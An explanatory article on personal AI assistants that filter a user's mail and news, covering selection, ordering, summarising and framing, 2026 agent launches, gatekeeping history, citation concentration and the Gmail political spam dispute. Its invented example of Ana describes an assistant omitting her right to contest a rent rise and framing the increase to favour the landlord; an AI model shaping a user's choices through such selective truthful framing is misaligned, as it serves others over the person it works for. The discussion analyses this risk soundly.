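# Personal AI intermediaries and fully AI-filtered information environments

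## What a personal AI intermediary is and how widely it is used

A personal AI intermediary is an AI assistant that determines which incoming information reaches a person and in what form. This can include email, news, search results, messages from friends or any other information. In a fully AI-filtered environment, nearly everything a person learns about the world has passed through such an assistant. Most people do not live in one yet, but parts of one are already available. In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, both launched assistants that can read a user's mail and raise matters the user never asked about.

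Opinions differ sharply on where this leads. A loyal assistant might shield its user from spam, fraud and manipulation far better than the user could alone. The same assistant might also serve its provider (the company or body that runs it and can change how it behaves), an advertiser or a government, and its user would have little way of noticing. Which outcome is more likely depends on what the assistant does to information, how much of a person's information it handles and whose interests it serves.

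### Four operations

An intermediary can select items, passing some on and holding others back, and it can order the ones it passes on. It can also summarise an item, replacing it with a shorter text, or frame a subject, presenting it so that some aspects stand out and suggest an interpretation.

In an invented example, Ana, who rents a flat, wakes to 40 new emails and 200 headlines from the outlets she follows. Her assistant shows her six emails and four stories. Most of the emails it holds back are advertising, but one is from an old colleague writing from a new address. It puts a letter from her landlord at the top of the list and a council vote on her bus route at the bottom, which she reaches only as she is about to leave. It cuts the landlord's four paragraphs to one line saying that the rent goes up 6% in March, and leaves out the paragraph on how to contest the increase. It then adds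 that the rise is in line with the neighbourhood, which makes paying seem natural. It could have written, just as truthfully, that this is the steepest rise in five years, which would have made arguing seem natural.

Every sentence Ana read was true, but she still leaves home not knowing that she can contest the rent or that her colleague wrote to her. Accuracy alone is a poor test of an intermediary, because someone who checked each line of the assistant's output against the originals would find no errors.

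Many familiar filters perform only some of these operations. A spam filter does almost nothing but select. Traditional search engines select and order material, as do social media feeds, which draw mostly on their own platforms. A newspaper editor performs all four operations, but produces the same paper for every reader. An executive's secretary performs them for one person, and so is the closest human precedent for the assistants discussed here. Language models let software do the same for an individual, across material from many senders, at a price ordinary people can afford.

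In *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2026) sort the software by capability. Chatbots answer only from what they learned in training. Answer engines fetch live web pages and write an answer from them. Task-executing agents can also act on other companies' services, for instance by booking or buying. They argue that all of these systems occupy the same position between the user and the source. But a system's capability is a poor guide to how much it filters. Someone who puts every question to a simple answer engine lets AI filter more of what they learn about the world than someone who uses a sophisticated agent only to book trains.

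### Why anyone filters

The standard explanation comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, in his 1971 paper *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. The supply of information can grow without limit, while a person's waking hours stay fixed. So "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to ration that attention.

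Simon drew from this the design rule that adding a computer or a new department to an organisation lightens everyone else's load only if it takes in more information than it gives out. Ana's 240 items would take her four hours at a minute each, whereas ten items take her ten minutes. An assistant that wrote a paragraph about each of the 240 would fail Simon's test even if every paragraph were good.

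Without an assistant, Ana already filters by skimming subject lines, following habit and reading whatever is at the top of the screen. To judge an AI intermediary fairly, we should compare it with those filters rather than with reading everything. But the argument shows only that some filter is necessary, not that there should be a single filter or that a company should run it.

### Degrees of reliance

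At the lowest level of reliance, the assistant only answers the user's questions. The user chooses the subject, and the assistant decides what to include in the answer. If Ana asks about rents, she at least knows that she hasn't asked about other subjects, such as buses.

A daily briefing that the user didn't ask for also chooses the subjects for her. OpenAI launched one, ChatGPT Pulse, in September 2025. According to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Pulse for Pro users, bringing proactive updates*, users received a set of cards each morning, which lasted only for that day unless they saved them or asked a follow-up question. Users could let Pulse draw on their Gmail and Google Calendar. Students who helped develop the feature found it more useful when they told it what they wanted to see, which gave them back some of the choice. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Knows What You Need Before You Ask* quotes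 the company calling Pulse a "first step" toward a ChatGPT that brings people what they need without being asked.

With a default filter, a user's mail and feeds reach her through the assistant, but she can still easily open the raw inbox. Users can now set up something like this themselves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users have been able to connect Apple's iCloud Mail to ChatGPT since late October to catch up on their inbox, and they can ask for an automatic summary whenever something new arrives in a channel they specify.

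The last degree is the fully filtered environment, in which the assistant is the only channel and the user has no second source to compare it with. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) contrast this with social media, whose users can still combine several platforms and invariably encounter some variety. An agent that browsed the whole web for someone would control both what that person saw and how it looked. They expect today's narrow agents, such as one for work email and another for groceries, to merge from the user's point of view into a single "digital concierge" for most or all of digital life. This forecast is based on how platform companies have behaved so far, and nobody has yet observed such a concierge in use across a large population.

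A person may also rely on an AI intermediary to different degrees for different matters. Someone may let an assistant triage all her mail and still hear about the bus route from a neighbour. Full filtering remains a limiting case in large part because people also get information from conversation, radios in taxis and posters in the street.

### Whom the intermediary serves

Ana's assistant chose wording that suited her landlord. Whether it did so by chance or by design depends on whom the assistant works for. Kapoor and colleagues offer a useful scheme for this, which places any intermediary, human or artificial, on three scales.

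One scale runs from representatives, who act on behalf of one party as a lawyer should, to go-betweens, who move back and forth between the parties as a matchmaker does. Another concerns whether the intermediary advances the interests of the person it acts for, its own or a third party's, and includes how much value it extracts from the dealings it handles. The last scale is how far the intermediary "constitutes" the relationship, meaning how far it determines what is possible between the parties at all. It runs from a neutral intermediary that passes everything along regardless of content to one that sets the terms of the relationship.

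An intermediary can rank high on one scale and low on another. A lawyer who pads the bill is still a representative, though a self-interested one. A telephone line connects two parties but barely shapes what they do with the connection. Kapoor and colleagues classify today's big digital platforms as constitutive, self-interested intermediaries. Amazon stands between buyers and sellers, and Google stands between searchers and websites.

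An assistant that filters someone's mail looks like a representative, since it has one user and runs errands in her name. It is also about as constitutive as an intermediary can be, because a sender whose message never gets through has no relationship with her at all. The power to select messages gives the assistant this role even if its provider means well. Most of the argument about these assistants is therefore about whose interests they serve. Kapoor and colleagues expect the first successful agents to serve the platform companies that have the users, data and money to build them, and they propose user-controlled "agent advocates" as the alternative.

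### The agents launched in 2026

OpenAI introduced its agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. The release notes describe them as agents that keep working between conversations, each with its own computer in the cloud. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do without asking. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. At first, OpenAI offered dots only to subscribers on its more expensive plans, and not to individual subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. A month later, dots began sending some American users unprompted text messages with updates that might be relevant to them.

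On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, including in Europe. Plus costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are mostly errands. In one example, a dot detects an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. A dot can also watch several websites for flats that fit a budget.

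All of this depends on filtering, though none of it is advertised as filtering. To flag one bill, a dot has to go through the others and treat them as not worth mentioning, and to watch for flats it has to discard most of the listings.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse, an AI agent that people message like a friend, in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse remembers details the user mentioned only once and makes unprompted suggestions, such as turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list. It is free for most uses and launched first in the United States. Much of the page describes safeguards. Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine, and a second agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Users decide whether Muse may only read their email or also send it. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys anything, keeps a complete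 record of what it has done and plans to do, and will forget things on request. Meta also says that Muse does not share conversations or stored data with the company's advertising systems.

These are Meta's claims about its own product. Even if they are accurate, they mostly cover what Muse may read and what it does in the outside world. By Meta's description, Muse would not ask for approval before leaving an email out of a morning summary, because that doesn't send or buy anything. Any assistant that asks for permission only for actions in the outside world could likewise omit information without asking.

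Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed in October. Its *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) announces an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent, initially as a research preview with a waiting list for paying subscribers in the United States. The new agents need wide access to be useful. According to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026), Muse and dots can both reach a user's emails and calendar. Some agents also report phone notifications.

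### How many people use them

The best figures come from two surveys by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. One is about generative AI, and its 2026 edition covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Felix Simon, a co-author, summarised the results in November in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026). Six of the nine countries have taken part since 2024, so their results show a trend. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025) supplies the earlier figures on overall use.

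| Share of respondents who, in the past week, | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used a standalone AI system such as ChatGPT | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| used generative AI to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| used it for news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

People who use AI to get information mostly use it for things they used to do with a search engine. In the six countries, 24% had researched a topic with AI, 20% had asked for advice and 18% had asked factual questions. In all these uses AI answers on request, which is the lightest degree of reliance. The survey counts people, not the share of their information that AI handled, so someone who asked one question counts the same as someone who asks an assistant about everything. A larger group, 57%, had seen or used AI-written answers that week because these appeared in a search engine they were already using.

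Only a minority of people use agents so far. Across the nine countries, 67% had not used one in the past week, 14% had used one for a real task, and 13% had tried one as an experiment. Felix Simon published these numbers on 10 November, three weeks before dots reached the Plus plan, so they cover at most the first weeks of the new products.

The institute's other survey, the Digital News Report, is much wider, with some questions asked in 45 markets. Its chapter on chatbots, Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news, which is the closest figure in either survey to a count of people approaching full filtering. Use is higher among the young (17% in the youngest age group against 5% in the oldest) and among the most intensive news consumers (18%,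 against 7% of those who get news once a day). People who get news from chatbots today therefore tend to have plenty of other news to compare it with, but later adopters may not.

People who use chatbots for news ask them to perform most of the four operations. The most common use is asking follow-up questions (42%). Others include getting the latest stories (35%), having stories summarised (34%) and asking whether a news source is reliable (33%), which leaves part of the judging to the chatbot as well as the reading. Few people in any market regularly click through to the original article.

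The two surveys found different levels of trust, but their questions also differed. In the Digital News Report, 20% of the public and 44% of chatbot users trust news from AI chatbots in general. In the nine-country study, 72% of those who had used AI for news trusted the answers they had sought out. Neither survey is evidence that the answers were right, since people who distrust a tool tend not to use it.

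It is less clear whether trust drives adoption. The Reuters Institute found that markets with more trust in chatbots for news also use them more, a considerably stronger link than for social media. Yet when the nine-country study asked people why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers and only 21% chose more reliable information. Perhaps people need a minimum of trust to start and then continue for convenience, or perhaps using the tools builds trust. One-off surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations. If convenience is the main motive, the public's low trust in AI news will do little to stop people from moving from asking questions to accepting AI briefings, and then to no longer opening their inboxes.

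## Gatekeeping by editors and by assistants

Newspaper editors held back most of the news long before software did. Researchers call deciding which items reach an audience "gatekeeping" and have studied it since the 1940s. They first focused on the person making the decision, then gradually found that much depends on who supplies the material, which is also true of AI assistants.

### Lewin's channels and White's wire editor

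The idea of gatekeeping came from research on food. In 1942 a team under the psychologist Kurt Lewin interviewed 107 housewives in a Midwestern town about why people eat what they eat. Lewin, in *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), reasoned that a family eats most of what is on its table, so explaining what people eat requires explaining how food gets there. It moves through channels such as shopping, gardening or canning, and at each step a "gatekeeper" decides whether it goes further. In these families the gatekeeper was nearly always the wife, though her husband's and children's tastes influenced her. Lewin also noticed that a force can change direction at the gate. A high price discourages a housewife from buying meat, but once she has bought it, the price makes her determined that someone will eat it.

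Lewin later pointed out that news travels through gates too. David Manning White, a journalism professor, followed this up in a 1950 study, which he reprinted with a new introduction in White (1964), *The "Gatekeeper"*. His subject, "Mr. Gates", chose the national and international stories for a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000. For a week in February 1949, Mr. Gates kept every piece of copy that three news agencies sent him. At one in the morning, after finishing his pages, he wrote on each rejected piece why he had turned it down, if he could remember. He had received about 12,400 column inches and used 1,297, roughly a tenth.

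White sorted the reasons into two groups. In 423 cases, Mr. Gates thought the event not worth reporting. The other 910 reasons concerned how he chose among reports of events he might have covered, and 640 of these were lack of space or late arrival. The notes that made the study famous were much rarer. He wrote "B.S." on 18 pieces, "Propaganda" on 16 and "He's too Red" on one. He also admitted to a prejudice against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". White concluded that news selection is "highly subjective", but his counts suggest that Mr. Gates rejected stories mainly for lack of space.

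### From personal taste to routines

Later researchers thought the individual editor had less influence. When Gieber (1956) studied the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies, he found them passive and without any real idea of their audience, as White acknowledged in his introduction. In *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, Reese and Ballinger (2001) argue that White overstated Mr. Gates's power by treating him as if he could choose from all the world's events. He chose among very similar agency reports, and the mix of subjects he printed largely matched the mix he received.

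Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, tested how the supply of stories affects selection in an experiment with 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio. Each editor picked 21 stories from each of two files of 98. One file held 14 stories in each of seven categories, and the other roughly copied the news agencies' usual mix. Accidents and disasters made up 14% of the first file and 21% of the editors' choices from it, but 7% of both the second file and the choices from it. Across the seven categories of the second file, supply and selection correlated at 0.71. The main exception was international news, which made up a quarter of that file but only 13% of the choices.

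Whitney and Becker inferred that editors take the agencies' proportions as a cue. An editor picking at random would also reproduce the proportions of the file, so the experiment doesn't prove that anyone was following a cue. Either way, a few people at the agencies strongly influenced the mix of news that local audiences got.

Shoemaker and Vos's *Gatekeeping Theory* (2009) groups these influences into five levels: the individual, communication routines, the organisation, social institutions and the social system. A deadline is a routine, and an owner's policy is an organisational influence. Routines predicted newspapers' selections better than reporters' personal traits did in a 2001 study by Shoemaker and colleagues, according to a summary by the AURA Lab at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville. An assistant's routines include which search index it queries and how many results it reads.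 Its organisation is the provider, and the institutions around it include publishers that license their articles or block its access. Someone who looks only for bias in the language model repeats White's mistake of overlooking the other levels.

The internet then weakened the reason for gatekeeping, which Bruns, in *Gatewatching, Not Gatekeeping* (2003), traced to the shortage of column space and air time. Online, readers could watch what many outlets published and point each other to it. Bruns, in *Gatewatching*, calls this "publicising" the news, as opposed to publishing it. Bloggers did this first, comparing outlets and complaining about omissions, and Twitter users later did it collectively. Bruns concedes that some gatewatchers cherry-pick stories to support an ideology.

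An assistant that scans hundreds of outlets for one user is a kind of gatewatcher, but the bloggers who did gatewatching worked in public, where others could argue with their choices.

### How an assistant differs from an editor

Mr. Gates chose one front page for 30,000 families, whom he pictured as people of average intelligence with varied interests. An assistant chooses for one person and can draw on her mail, her questions and her reading history. This gives it an advantage over Gieber's editors, who hardly knew who their readers were.

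Anyone could buy Mr. Gates's newspaper and compare it with a rival paper, and White could compare it with the wire copy. Only Ana, the tenant in the earlier example, sees her morning briefing. Researchers can question the same assistant from test accounts, but what it tells those accounts may differ from what it tells Ana.

Editors also work under professional norms. Mr. Gates thought readers were entitled both to news that pleased them and to news that told them what was going on in the world. He disliked "Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer" but ran stories about them anyway. An assistant has no profession, only the training and instructions its provider gives it. A provider could build in the same norm, and the assistant might apply it more evenly than Mr. Gates did with news about the Catholic Church. The provider could also remove the norm in an update without telling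 anyone.

The legal difference between editors and assistants is smaller than it first seems. A person libelled by a newspaper can sue, but a reader generally cannot sue over a story it left out, so editors have seldom had to defend omissions in court. Governments have mostly protected readers by keeping several owners in the market, through licence caps, merger reviews and limits on cross-ownership. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, points out that these national tools target owners and that no media regulator holds AI systems accountable.

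That approach works only if people can find elsewhere what one editor rejects. White doubted that a wire editor could play down a story that the local radio station was playing up. Most users of AI assistants still have other sources like that. In a fully filtered environment, other outlets would still publish, but their stories would reach the user only through the assistant that had already rejected them. This difference matters more than the others because an omission does little harm if the reader soon hears the story elsewhere.

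### A story outside the user's habits

Suppose Ana never opens stories about local government finance. The local paper correctly reports that her council is close to bankruptcy and will cut services. Her assistant leaves the story out because nothing in her history suggests she would read it.

Ana would probably have skipped the article in a newspaper too, but she would have seen the headline. In a second or two she would have learned that the council was in trouble, and she might have decided that council finance interested her. The assistant removes that chance, and every month without a council story in her history then looks like further evidence that she doesn't want one.

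Mr. Gates might also have dropped the story, but he would have based that decision on the story itself, whereas the assistant predicts how Ana will respond to it. If an editor wrongly thinks a story is unimportant, a rival or a critic can tell him so. The assistant's prediction about Ana may be accurate, in which case there is no such mistake to point out. Yet if 50,000 residents have similar habits and assistants, hardly anyone hears about the bankruptcy, even though nobody judged it unimportant.

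The obvious remedy is a rule that any major local event gets one line, whatever the user's habits. Reading these lines would take Ana a few seconds a day. But someone has to define "major", and if the provider does, it makes Mr. Gates's kind of judgement for millions of people at once. Ana could write the rule herself, though she would have to know in advance which subjects she would regret missing. The omission is an error if the assistant's job is to keep her informed, but not if its job is to show her what she will read. A provider that measures success by how often users open the items has chosen the latter.

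### Which outlets AI systems cite

Nobody can audit Ana's briefing from outside, but several researchers have counted the sources in AI systems' answers. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations that 12 models gave to users of a public comparison site between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8% of OpenAI's. The models rarely cited low-quality outlets.

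Users put little pressure on assistants' choice of news outlets. In 1,534 head-to-head comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, Yang found no significant link between users' preferences and the quality or political leaning of the outlets cited.

A smaller British audit shows how much an outlet's visibility depends on the AI tool. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links.

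| Tool | Share of answers using the BBC | Share using the Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | 58% |
| Google Gemini | 0% | 53% |
| Perplexity | 36% | not given |
| Google AI Overviews (61 queries) | 52.5% | not given |

Even Google's two products treated the BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, in opposite ways. IPPR attributes such differences partly to business arrangements. The Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to block AI companies from using its content. An outlet can therefore be missing from an assistant's version of the wire file before any selection begins. Lewin's example of expensive meat may also be relevant, since a company that has paid for a newspaper's articles has a reason to use them. Tobitt (2026) reported in Press Gazette's *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that, on average, a single brand received 34% of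 each tool's journalistic citations.

Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, compared the British results with 2017 data on how people in the UK got their news. News discovery through the AI tools was more concentrated than through direct visits, search, social media, television or print. He warns that the data are not directly comparable, since most of the older figures come from tracking real users and the new ones from test prompts.

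Carragher made a broader comparison using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all market shares in per cent. Four outlets with 25% each score 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Across 76 countries, the citations of five AI systems were more concentrated than web traffic to the same outlets, with an index typically between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as high. Some of this extra concentration is unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few sources. State-controlled media received 16.7% of the citations to a country's outlets when users asked in the country's own language, and 6.0% when they asked in English. The difference came mainly from Russia and China.

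Citation counts don't include what a model uses without credit. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off and found that the answers from all four showed extensive knowledge of Canadian current events. According to Local News Initiative's *Researchers document AI firms' pilfering of news sites* (2026), the audit calls the failure to name sources a "design choice" because the companies are technically able to name them.

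These audits show that AI systems select heavily and that the choice of system matters, but they provide much less evidence about personal assistants. All of them examined answers to questions, and IPPR switched personalisation off, so none measured what an assistant leaves out of one person's mail or morning briefing.

### Click-through and publisher traffic

Users can bypass the gatekeeper by following a link to the original source. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, 4% of all respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The gap is partly due to how few people use AI for news. Only 9% did in these markets, so roughly four in ten of them say they click through regularly. Search has many more news users, so its figure would be higher even if each of them were no more likely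 to click.

People may also overestimate how often they click. Carragher cites an estimate that users follow about one AI citation link in twenty. That could still be consistent with what people report, since someone who often opens one source may ignore the others in the answer. People who click from chatbots are less likely than search users to want more detail (51% against 59%) and more likely to want to verify the news or learn about the source.

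Publishers depend on visits to their sites for advertising and subscriptions. IPPR reports that people are only about half as likely to click on news links when Google shows an AI Overview. It also reports that publishers expect to lose 43% of their search traffic within three years, though this is a forecast by companies that want AI firms to pay them.

The remaining visits may also go to fewer companies. Carragher calculates that if all unpaid search traffic followed the citations in AI Overviews, the concentration of US news ownership would rise by 33%, compared with 10% from the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. Nobody has yet shown that traffic follows citations, and the low click rate is a reason to doubt it.

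Low click rates could still reduce the supply of news. Newspapers paid the wire agencies even for the nine-tenths of the copy that Mr. Gates threw away, but when an AI tool summarises an unlicensed article, the publisher earns money only from the few readers who click.

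## Spam filters and the dispute over political email

Spam filters were the first automated intermediaries that most people accepted. A filter examines all of a person's incoming mail and moves some of it to a folder the person seldom opens. Few users object, because an unfiltered inbox would be worse. Google (2022) wrote to US election regulators that spam makes up roughly half of all email traffic and that Gmail, with more than 1.5 billion users, blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. emailexpert's *The Red Flag Weekend* reports that when Gmail's filtering broke down one weekend, promotional mail flooded people's main inboxes, and some legitimate messages arrived under a red banner warning that Gmail had not scanned them.

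American political campaigns have complained loudly about spam filters for years. Republicans accuse Gmail of hiding their mail from voters who asked for it, and their complaints have led to an unusual amount of evidence about an automated filter's bias. Much of the argument is about how these filters decide what counts as spam.

### The Bayesian filter

Early filters followed hand-written rules, such as blocking any message that contained a certain phrase. In 1998 the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and colleagues proposed filters that learn from examples instead, and the programmer Paul Graham popularised the idea in a 2002 essay, *A Plan for Spam*. Such a filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in wanted mail, then uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to estimate how likely a new message is to be spam.

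Suppose that half of all incoming mail is spam and that the word "refinance" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of wanted mail. Out of 1,000 spam messages, 200 contain the word. Out of 1,000 wanted messages, 10 do. So 200 of the 210 messages containing "refinance" are spam, or 95%. As a formula:

P(spam | word) = (0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

The word multiplies the odds of spam by 20. If only one message in five were spam, the odds would start at 1 to 4 and rise to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Further words multiply the odds again. A second word five times as common in spam would take the original message from 20 to 1 up to 100 to 1, or 99%. The name of the user's sister, if it is 20 times as common in wanted mail, would then lower the odds to 5 to 1.

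Multiplying like this assumes that words occur independently within each kind of mail. Because some words, such as "mortgage" and "refinance", tend to appear together, the probabilities come out too extreme, but the method still sorts mail well. It also adapts to individual users. A mortgage broker's filter, trained on her own mail, would not treat "refinance" as a sign of spam.

### The cost of a lost message

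A 95% chance of spam may not be enough to justify blocking a message, because losing a wanted email usually does more harm than seeing an unwanted one. Say that seeing one spam message costs the user 1 unit and losing a wanted message costs L units. If a message has probability p of being spam, delivering it costs p on average and blocking it costs (1 − p) × L. Blocking is better when p > (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to:

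p > L / (1 + L)

| Losing a wanted message is as bad as seeing | Block only above |
|---|---|
| 1 spam message | 50% |
| 9 spam messages | 90% |
| 99 spam messages | 99% |
| 999 spam messages | 99.9% |

The "refinance" message should therefore be delivered if losing a wanted email is more than 20 times as bad as seeing spam. Sahami's team set the threshold for classifying a message as spam at 99.9%. Graham set his at 90% but counted every word in wanted mail twice, which also made the filter more likely to deliver a message.

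Data cannot determine the value of L. It is lower if the filter moves blocked mail to a folder the user sometimes checks than if it deletes the mail. It also depends on whose losses count. A misfiled fundraising email may cost the campaign $50 and the reader nothing, and a provider that sets the threshold for its users' convenience has no reason to include the campaign's loss.

### From words to senders

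Spammers learned to misspell suspicious words and paste in innocent text, so providers came to rely more on who sent a message and how recipients reacted to it. Google's letter lists the sender's internet address and domain, whether the sender has proved its identity, and feedback from users. Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) distinguishes global filters from filters specific to one user. If Ana moves a shop's email to her spam folder, the shop's later messages will generally go there too. If enough people do the same, the shop's reputation suffers and its mail may start going to other recipients' spam folders.

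A sender's mail can also go to spam when recipients ignore it. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, all of the US Fund for Unicef's mail to Gmail addresses was at one point landing in spam, probably because so many recipients never opened it. The charity dropped everyone who hadn't opened a message in a year, which cut its list from 1.6 million addresses to 750,000, and its mail returned to the inbox.

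Three technical standards help prevent senders from exploiting someone else's reputation. SPF lets the owner of a domain list the servers allowed to send its mail, DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC tells the receiving service what to do when those checks fail. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them and make unsubscribing easy since February 2024. Google also tells senders to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.3%. In a mailing to 100,000 people, 300 complaints reach that limit, so a few hundred recipients can affect what everyone else on the list receives.

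Small senders may never learn what they did wrong. IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* describes OutVoice, a four-person company whose emails went to spam, some with phishing alerts. As far as its staff knew, all they could do was fill in a Google form. Judging senders by reputation also puts new ones at a disadvantage. Ana's old colleague, whose email her assistant held back, was writing from a new address with no history.

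### The North Carolina State study

The political dispute intensified in 2022, when Iqbal, Khan and two other computer scientists at North Carolina State University published *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, a study of the 2020 election. They opened 102 new accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 emails from July to November 2020. The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched and used the other 12 to test how the filters responded to users.

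In the untouched Gmail accounts, 67.6% of Republican mail went to spam, compared with 8.2% of Democratic mail. Outlook, by contrast, sent 95.8% of Democratic and 75.4% of Republican mail to spam, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic mail. The age, ethnicity and gender the researchers assigned to the account holders made no difference.

Reading the emails barely changed anything, but moving them between folders changed Gmail's behaviour a great deal:

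| Gmail accounts | Democratic mail in spam | Republican mail in spam |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| After repeatedly moving all inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| After repeatedly moving all spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

A Gmail user who kept moving campaign mail out of spam would therefore soon have received nearly all of it from both parties. The same actions hardly changed Outlook's filtering. The figures for each type of user action come from only four Gmail accounts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop from 67.6% to 5.3% is too large to dismiss.

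### The election complaint and the lawsuit

In April 2022 three Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, that Google's filtering of Republican mail was in effect an illegal corporate contribution to Democrats. They estimated that Gmail had cost their candidates $1.5 billion in the 2020 cycle. According to Fox News, they based this on the $737 million that Gmail users had given through WinRed, the main Republican fundraising platform, and on the study's implication that only 32% of the emails had reached inboxes. The estimate assumes that the missing emails would have raised as much per message as the delivered ones. It also treats committed donors' inboxes like untouched test accounts, although the same study found that Gmail adapts quickly when people move messages out of spam.

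Before the FEC ruled, Google offered a concession, a pilot programme that would exempt registered campaigns' bulk mail from Gmail's spam algorithm. The FEC approved the pilot in *AO 2022-14* (2022). The first email from each sender would carry a notice asking whether the user wanted more, and later messages would go to spam if the user said no. Critics on the left objected too. Civic Shout's *Comments in Opposition to Advisory Opinion Request 2022-14* called the pilot itself an illegal contribution to Republicans. The pilot ran from September 2022 to January 2023 and removed senders who consistently had 5% of their mail reported as spam. According to The Verge Today, the Republican National Committee (RNC) had still not applied a few weeks before the midterm elections.

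The FEC voted 6–0 in January 2023 to dismiss the complaint. The commission reasoned in its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) that even if the filter affected the parties differently, it was not a political contribution as long as Google ran it for commercial reasons. The commission also observed that Google had not explained in any detail why the gap existed.

The RNC sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had diverted its mail to spam for a short period each month from February to September. Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the case, calling the claim of bad faith "pure speculation". According to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, the RNC then further alleged that the diversions had stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more mail than before. The judge dismissed the case again, this time permanently.

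The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld this in January 2026. Its ruling in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) rests largely on the fact that the RNC was not a Gmail user. The RNC had invoked California's law on common carriers, businesses that offer to carry people, goods or messages for the public. The judges doubted that the law covered email, and held that in any case Google provides filtering as a service to its users, not to outside senders. They added that a duty of care towards senders might discourage useful spam filtering. The ruling sets no precedent, and no court has examined how Gmail's filter treated the RNC, because the case ended before any evidence was gathered. The ruling also leaves open what Google legally owes a user who misses mail she wanted.

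### The 2025 letter and the 2026 programme

In August 2025 the New York Post reported that Gmail was marking emails with links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, as dangerous. Two weeks later Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to the head of Google's parent company. In the letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), he warned that filtering one party's messages while delivering similar ones from the other could be an unfair or deceptive practice. He relied on press reports and public comments, and said an investigation could follow. Google replied that its filters apply equally to all senders. Techdirt's *FTC Chair Ferguson's Ridiculous Crusade* argued that the First Amendment protects filtering decisions and that the letter was an attempt at intimidation.

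The immediate cause seems to have been SURBL, a Dutch service whose blocklist many email providers consult. According to a New York Post story reposted by Horton (2025), SURBL had agreed to remove WinRed from its blocklist without saying why WinRed was on it, and Google had stopped using SURBL's data.

A year later, Google revived its programme for campaigns. Since 8 September 2026, US candidates, parties and political committees have been able to register as verified senders. According to Greenwood's *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (2026), they must pass identity and background checks and keep spam reports below 0.3% over 14 days. The pilot's limit was 5%. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), the Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington called the programme a "VIP lane" that would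 flood users with unwanted mail. In the same article, a Google spokesman said it keeps users "fully in control of their inboxes".

### Unequal outcomes, unequal treatment and intent

People on both sides tend to conflate three claims. The first is that more Republican than Democratic mail goes to spam. The second is that Gmail treats similar messages differently depending on the sender's party. The third, and most serious, is that Google does this on purpose.

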